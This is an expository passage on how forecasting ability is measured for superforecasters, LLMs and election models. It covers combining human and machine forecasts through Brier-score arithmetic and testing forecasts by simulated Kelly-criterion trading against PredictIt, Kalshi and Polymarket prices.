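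Another objection is that forecasters may be copying market prices. The July post celebrated the first AI system to rank above superforecasters on ForecastBench's questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, but the forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The copier line*, a pseudonymous analysis (Dominus, 2026), found no forecaster on the benchmark that reliably beat the price it was given, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. A high rank on these questions is therefore weak evidence of independent skill for both people and AI systems.

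Good Judgment adds that LLMs have not equalled superforecasters in its work for clients, where questions often concern new situations with little data. It concedes that the sample is small, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. But the claim matches what Morstatter said about SAGE in 2019, and the public tests have few questions about such situations. Many of the "market" questions on ForecastBench could be settled from a database, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

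### Whether people still add anything

SAGE combined people with machines that were slightly worse than the best human crowd. Now that the machines are about as good, one might expect the people to be unnecessary. The arithmetic of the Brier score shows why that does not follow. If a person forecasts p and a machine forecasts q, then on the 0-to-1 scale:

score of the average = average of the two scores − (p − q)² / 4

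Suppose a person's forecast is 60%, a machine's forecast is 80%, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10, but the averaged forecast of 70% has a squared error of only 0.09. So if people and machines are equally accurate over many questions, averaging their forecasts gives a lower average error than using either alone, as long as they sometimes disagree.

The formula also shows that a plain average improves on the machine only if the crowd's score is worse than the machine's by less than half the average squared difference between their forecasts. If the forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points, averaging helps as long as the crowd's score is less than 0.02 worse. If they differ by 10 points, the limit is 0.005. Giving the crowd less weight would extend this range, but a machine that copies the crowd gains almost nothing from the combination.

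Few studies have directly tested combined forecasts, and most of those used machines that were not yet as accurate as human crowds. In the 2024 study of twelve LLMs, Schoenegger and colleagues also showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the human median and let them revise their forecasts. The revised forecasts were more accurate, but averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better. In 2025, researchers at the investment firm Bridgewater reported that their LLM system was less accurate than prediction-market prices, but that a mixture of the two was more accurate than the prices alone.

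When people and machines forecast equally well overall, the most useful evidence is how their performance differs. In spring 2026, the professionals did better than the bots on 64% of Metaculus's questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots were ahead on numerical questions, although that comparison covers only 21 questions, and behind on yes-no and multiple-choice ones. This resembles the pattern in SAGE and suggests that combining the two teams' forecasts would beat either team alone. Metaculus scored the teams separately, so the size of any gain is unknown.

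Adding more forecasters does not always improve a forecast. In summer 2026, the ten best bots together scored −0.3 against the professionals, but all 274 bots together scored −12.1. SAGE's data showed the same effect among people. In a simulation, dropping the worst performers and limiting the number of forecasts on popular questions improved the Brier score from 0.397 to 0.375, using only 38% of the forecasts.

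Combining forecasts also fails when all the forecasters make the same mistake. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that both human and AI forecasters keep underestimating AI progress. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year.

De Neufville notes that top human forecasters already use AI for research, so some of the "human" scores of 2026 may reflect AI help. If so, the Metaculus results compare AI systems with AI-assisted people, and people working without AI might do worse.

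People may still add the most on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash. AI systems did markedly worse on these when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about late 2025, and experts told Alexander that the systems probably remain behind top superforecasters. Cost is another reason to use people selectively. Astral Codex Ten paid $8 for an AI forecast that took five minutes, while a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and can take weeks. SAGE used machines to cover questions that too few people had answered. It would make more sense for a hybrid built today to use machines for every question and add people only where the machines' record is poor.

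## Testing a forecaster by betting its forecasts against a market

A forecaster that copies the market price gets the same Brier score as the market. But if it bet on its forecasts, it would make no profit, because it would never have a reason to trade. Morstatter and his colleagues, including the economist Rajiv Sethi, test models by simulating a trader that believes a model's probabilities and buys and sells at the prices of a real prediction market. They judge the model by the trader's profit. They tested no LLMs this way, only statistical election models, which rely heavily on polls.

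*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) traces the idea to a proposal Crane made for the 2018 US midterm elections.

### Why profit instead of average error

An example shows why Sethi and his co-authors object to daily averages of Brier scores. Suppose the market stays at 50% on an event that later happens, while a badly built model rises to 70% for ten days and then falls back to 50%. On those ten days the model scores 0.09 against the market's 0.25, so its average makes it look like the better forecaster. But the simulated trader earns nothing, because it buys at 0.50 when the model rises and sells at 0.50 when the model falls back.

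After the 2024 Democratic convention, Nate Silver's model, Silver Bulletin, lowered Kamala Harris's poll numbers to allow for a temporary bounce that never came. Crane and Strumpf show that the model's probability of a Trump victory drifted up for two weeks and then back down, while no market price did. Because Trump won, the drift improved the model's daily scores.

The other problem is the small number of outcomes. A daily forecast for 13 states over seven months gives about 2,800 forecasts but only 13 results, and those tend to go the same way. Trading adds a little evidence from price movements before the results are known. For example, a trader that buys at 0.50 and sells at 0.60 has made money before anyone votes. The researchers warn against treating their comparison of model and market as "a meaningful horse race".

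### How the trader decides

Suppose a contract costs 0.50 and pays 1 if an event happens, and the trader puts the probability at 60%. A trader that maximised only its expected winnings would stake all its money. Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2021), in *Models, Markets, and the Forecasting of Elections*, therefore made their trader averse to risk. It maximises the expected logarithm of its final wealth, so a loss counts for more than an equal gain.

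Let the starting wealth be 1, the belief p, the price q and the stake f. The stake buys f/q contracts, so the trader ends with 1 − f + f/q if the event happens and 1 − f if it does not. It chooses f to maximise

p log(1 − f + f/q) + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

f = (p − q) / (1 − q)

In the example, the stake is (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 20% of wealth, which buys 0.4 contracts. The trader ends with 1.2 times its starting wealth if the event happens and 0.8 times if it does not. This rule is the Kelly criterion. If the model's probability is below the price, the trader bets against the event in the same way.

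With this stake, final wealth is p/q if the event happens and (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it does not. A single bet therefore compares the model and the market on the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule that takes the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The test goes beyond ordinary scoring only because the trader keeps trading.

If the price rises to 0.60 the next day and the model stays at 60%, the trader's 0.4 contracts are worth 0.24, which brings its total to 1.04 with the 0.80 it has in cash. The forecast now matches the price, so the trader sells and keeps the 4% gain whatever happens later. If the price falls to 0.40 instead, the trader has 0.96 and, under the formula, stakes a third of that. This doubles its holding to 0.8 contracts, so it will lose more if the price keeps falling.

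A trader that holds several contracts should choose all its holdings together, because one polling error could cause losses on many of them at once. Thirteen states with two parties have 8,192 possible combinations of winners, and a model that gave a probability to each could be used to measure that risk. Sethi and colleagues describe this version of the test but had only a separate probability for each state, so they simulated 13 traders, one per state, with $1,000 each. Their test therefore ignored the links between the states.

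The evaluator also chooses how risk-averse the trader is. The 2021 paper uses a family of utility functions with an adjustable degree of risk aversion, which is 1 for the logarithmic trader. With a risk aversion of 2, the trader in the example would stake about 10% of its wealth, and with 0.5 it would stake about 38%. The choice changes the size of any profit, but Sethi and colleagues found in their 2025 paper that the ranking of the models stayed the same over a wide range of settings.

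### Results against PredictIt

The 2021 paper compared *The Economist*'s model of the 2020 US presidential election with daily prices on the PredictIt exchange from 1 April to 2 November. On average, the model and the market were almost equally accurate, with Brier scores of 0.1523 and 0.1539 on the 0-to-1 scale. The market did better in the spring and the model from September. A plain average of the two did better than either, at 0.1499, because their errors differed. The model gave Biden too high a chance of winning Florida and North Carolina, while the market gave him too low a chance in Minnesota and New Hampshire, which he won.

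The 13 traders turned $13,000 into $15,045, a return of 16%. The Wisconsin trader began by betting against Biden but soon switched to betting on him. By the eve of the election, it had less than $90 in cash and almost 1,500 Biden contracts, because the model put his chance of winning the state at 97% and the market put it at about 68%. Biden won the state by 0.6 percentage points, and the trader made 57%. If Biden had lost, the trader would have lost more than 90%.

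Nearly all of the overall profit came from the election result. On the eve of the election, the 13 portfolios were worth $13,038, so seven months of trading had earned only $38. The price movements, which were meant to add evidence beyond the 13 results, showed almost no advantage for the model.

Sethi and colleagues checked how much the profit depended on luck by reversing the results in the three closest states, all of which Biden won.

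| States given to Trump | Total profit | Return |
|---|---|---|
| None (actual result) | $2,045 | 16% |
| Georgia | $1,310 | 10% |
| Wisconsin | $561 | 4% |
| Arizona and Wisconsin | −$187 | −1% |
| Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin | −$922 | −7% |

Biden won Arizona and Wisconsin by a combined 31,141 votes. Had he lost both states, the same forecasts would have failed the test. The researchers suggest reporting this number of votes, or the number of states, alongside the profit to show how fragile the profit is.

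In a later working paper, Sethi and colleagues repeated the test with weekly data from 2016 and again found a modest profit. *Evaluating Prediction Mechanisms* (Sethi, Seager and colleagues, 2024) added a second model, FiveThirtyEight's, and the congressional elections of 2020 and 2022, still using PredictIt prices.

The 2021 paper also proposes putting such a trader into a live market as another way to combine human and machine forecasts. In its example, the trader has $1,000 and a model that gives three outcomes probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%. The trader offers to buy 48 contracts on the first outcome at $0.29 and to sell 46 at $0.31. If a person sells it 48 contracts, it lowers its prices to $0.28 and $0.30. People could always trade with it, and the model's influence on the price would grow or shrink with its profits. The researchers did not try this with real people.

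### The 2024 election

For the 2025 paper, Sethi and colleagues tested models from FiveThirtyEight, *The Economist* and Silver Bulletin against prices on Polymarket, a much larger exchange, from early August to election day. The contracts covered the presidency, the popular vote, 15 states, 11 Senate races and 13 House races. None of the three models beat the market on who would win the presidency, but some beat it convincingly in less visible races.

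Crane and Strumpf found a similar but narrower pattern on another exchange, Kalshi, which supplied their data. Their simpler trader bought one contract per race per day on the side the forecaster favoured, over the last month of the campaign (six days for the House). The table shows its profit or loss per dollar staked, before fees.

| Forecaster the trader followed | Presidency | Seven battleground states | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
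|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver Bulletin | −$0.92 | – | – | – |
| FiveThirtyEight | −$0.92 | −$0.83 | +$0.05 | +$0.58 |
| *The Economist* | −$1.00 | −$0.50 | −$0.07 | – |
| Polymarket's prices | +$0.73 | +$0.49 | +$0.05 | $0.00 (16 districts) |

The large losses on the presidency are a poor measure of how bad the models were. *The Economist*'s forecast was below Kalshi's price for Trump on all 30 days, so the trader bought Harris 30 times and lost every bet on a single result. If she had won, the same trades would have earned about $1.30 per dollar. Polymarket's large gain likewise came from prices that were on average only 2.4 percentage points higher than Kalshi's.

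Andrew Gelman, a statistician who worked on *The Economist*'s model, made the same objection to the 2025 paper by Sethi and colleagues. He wrote that despite its daily data, the paper has a sample size of one, because it covers a single national election. He also thinks *The Economist*'s model would have done better in the test if it had included his colleague Ben Goodrich's ideas, so the result may depend on one modelling decision.

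### Costs, thin markets and the choice of exchange

The 16% return for 2020 excludes PredictIt's 10% fee on traders' profits. If the fee had applied only to the final profit in each winning state, it would have cost about $334 and lowered the return to 13%. Charging it on every profitable sale would have cost more. The simulation also leaves out the gap between buying and selling prices. Sethi and colleagues reply that this gap was usually a penny and that traders with $1,000 were too small to move the price. That is reasonable for the battleground states, where people traded more than 58 million contracts.

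The assumption that a trader's bets don't move the price is less reasonable for obscure races, where the models did best. Kalshi's 24 House contracts drew $236,000 in total, or about $10,000 each, so a trader with $1,000 could have moved the price against itself. Crane and Strumpf suspect that prices in these races were poor because there was too little money to attract good traders. They add that six days are too few to rule out a bad week.

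A model can also pass the test on one exchange and fail it on another. In the last month of the 2024 campaign, Trump's average price implied about a 53% chance of winning on PredictIt, 57% on Kalshi and nearly 60% on Polymarket. A model that kept his chance at 55% would typically have bet on Trump at PredictIt's prices and won, but on Harris at Polymarket's and lost. Such gaps were common. *Prediction Markets?*, Clinton and Huang's study of about 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of the campaign, found that prices for identical contracts diverged across exchanges, according to *Prediction Markets as Complex Adaptive Systems*.

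### Accuracy or the market's mistakes

A trader can profit only where the price is wrong, so a forecaster's profit depends partly on how accurate the market is. The day after the networks called the 2020 election, PredictIt still gave Biden only an 86% chance of winning Arizona, and Sethi and colleagues suspect that traders convinced of a Trump victory had distorted prices before the vote too. *How good are election prediction markets?* (2022) notes that two years later markets predicted a Republican wave that never came, while the polls were accurate on average. A poll-based model therefore needed no special skill to find good bets that year.

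Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, make the link between accuracy and profit exact. For a yes-no question, a trader that buys 2(p − q) contracts earns

profit = market's Brier score − forecaster's Brier score + (p − q)² − cost of moving the price

The first two terms compare accuracy on the 0-to-1 scale, and the third increases with the forecaster's disagreement with the market. A forecaster can therefore be less accurate than the market and still make money. In one of the paper's examples, the true probability is 60%, the price is 0.50 and the forecast is 90%. The forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.33, worse than the market's 0.25, but it makes an expected profit of 0.08 per question because its forecast and the true probability are both above the price.

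The logarithmic trader would stake 80% of its wealth on the same forecast, for an expected gain of 16%. If it carried its wealth from one such question to the next, that wealth would typically shrink by about a quarter per question. But the 2021 test gave each state its own budget, so this badly overconfident forecaster would probably make a profit over enough independent races.

Ignoring costs, the trader in the formula makes money on average exactly when mixing a little of the forecast into the market price would improve the price's Brier score. Profit therefore measures what a forecast adds to the market, which is useful to know but is not the same as accuracy. Sethi and colleagues accept this relative standard. They argue that a model that keeps losing money would run out of funds and have no lasting effect on prices, so only a profitable model can improve a market's forecast.

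This test can underrate influential models. Gelman points out that traders read the models' published forecasts. If traders have already moved the price to match a good forecast, betting on that forecast earns nothing.

### LLM forecasts against market prices

LLMs can also forecast more accurately than the market and still lose money. Gu and colleagues cite a leaderboard by Yang and colleagues (2025) that turns AI forecasts into trades. Every AI agent on it lost money, although several had better scores than the market. Fees, the gap between buying and selling prices, and the way an agent sizes its bets can all explain such losses. Even the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets, can fail when a question has three or more possible answers. Gu and colleagues construct a case in which the forecaster has a better expected Brier score than the market, but a Kelly trader using its forecasts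 would lose 28% of its money on average.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports better results from a simulation on Polymarket questions. Four LLMs placed bets of one contract each, with an extra cent added to the price for costs. All four made a profit. Two models the researchers had trained for forecasting did best, earning $54 on $428 and $52 on $433, or 12 to 13%. But when Polymarket was highly confident, the best model was no better than chance at betting against it. Bets this small also avoid the problem of moving the price, and a simulation on past questions is reliable only if information about the outcomes didn't leak to the models.

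Gu and colleagues tested several betting rules on thousands of AI forecasts. Better accuracy reliably led to profit only under rules that derive the stake from a proper scoring rule, as their formula does. Some agents were less accurate than the market but still made money because their forecasts differed enough from its prices. The team also had an AI agent trade real money on Kalshi for a month and reported a good return. However, one co-author works for Kalshi's research arm, and a month of trading is too short to rule out luck.
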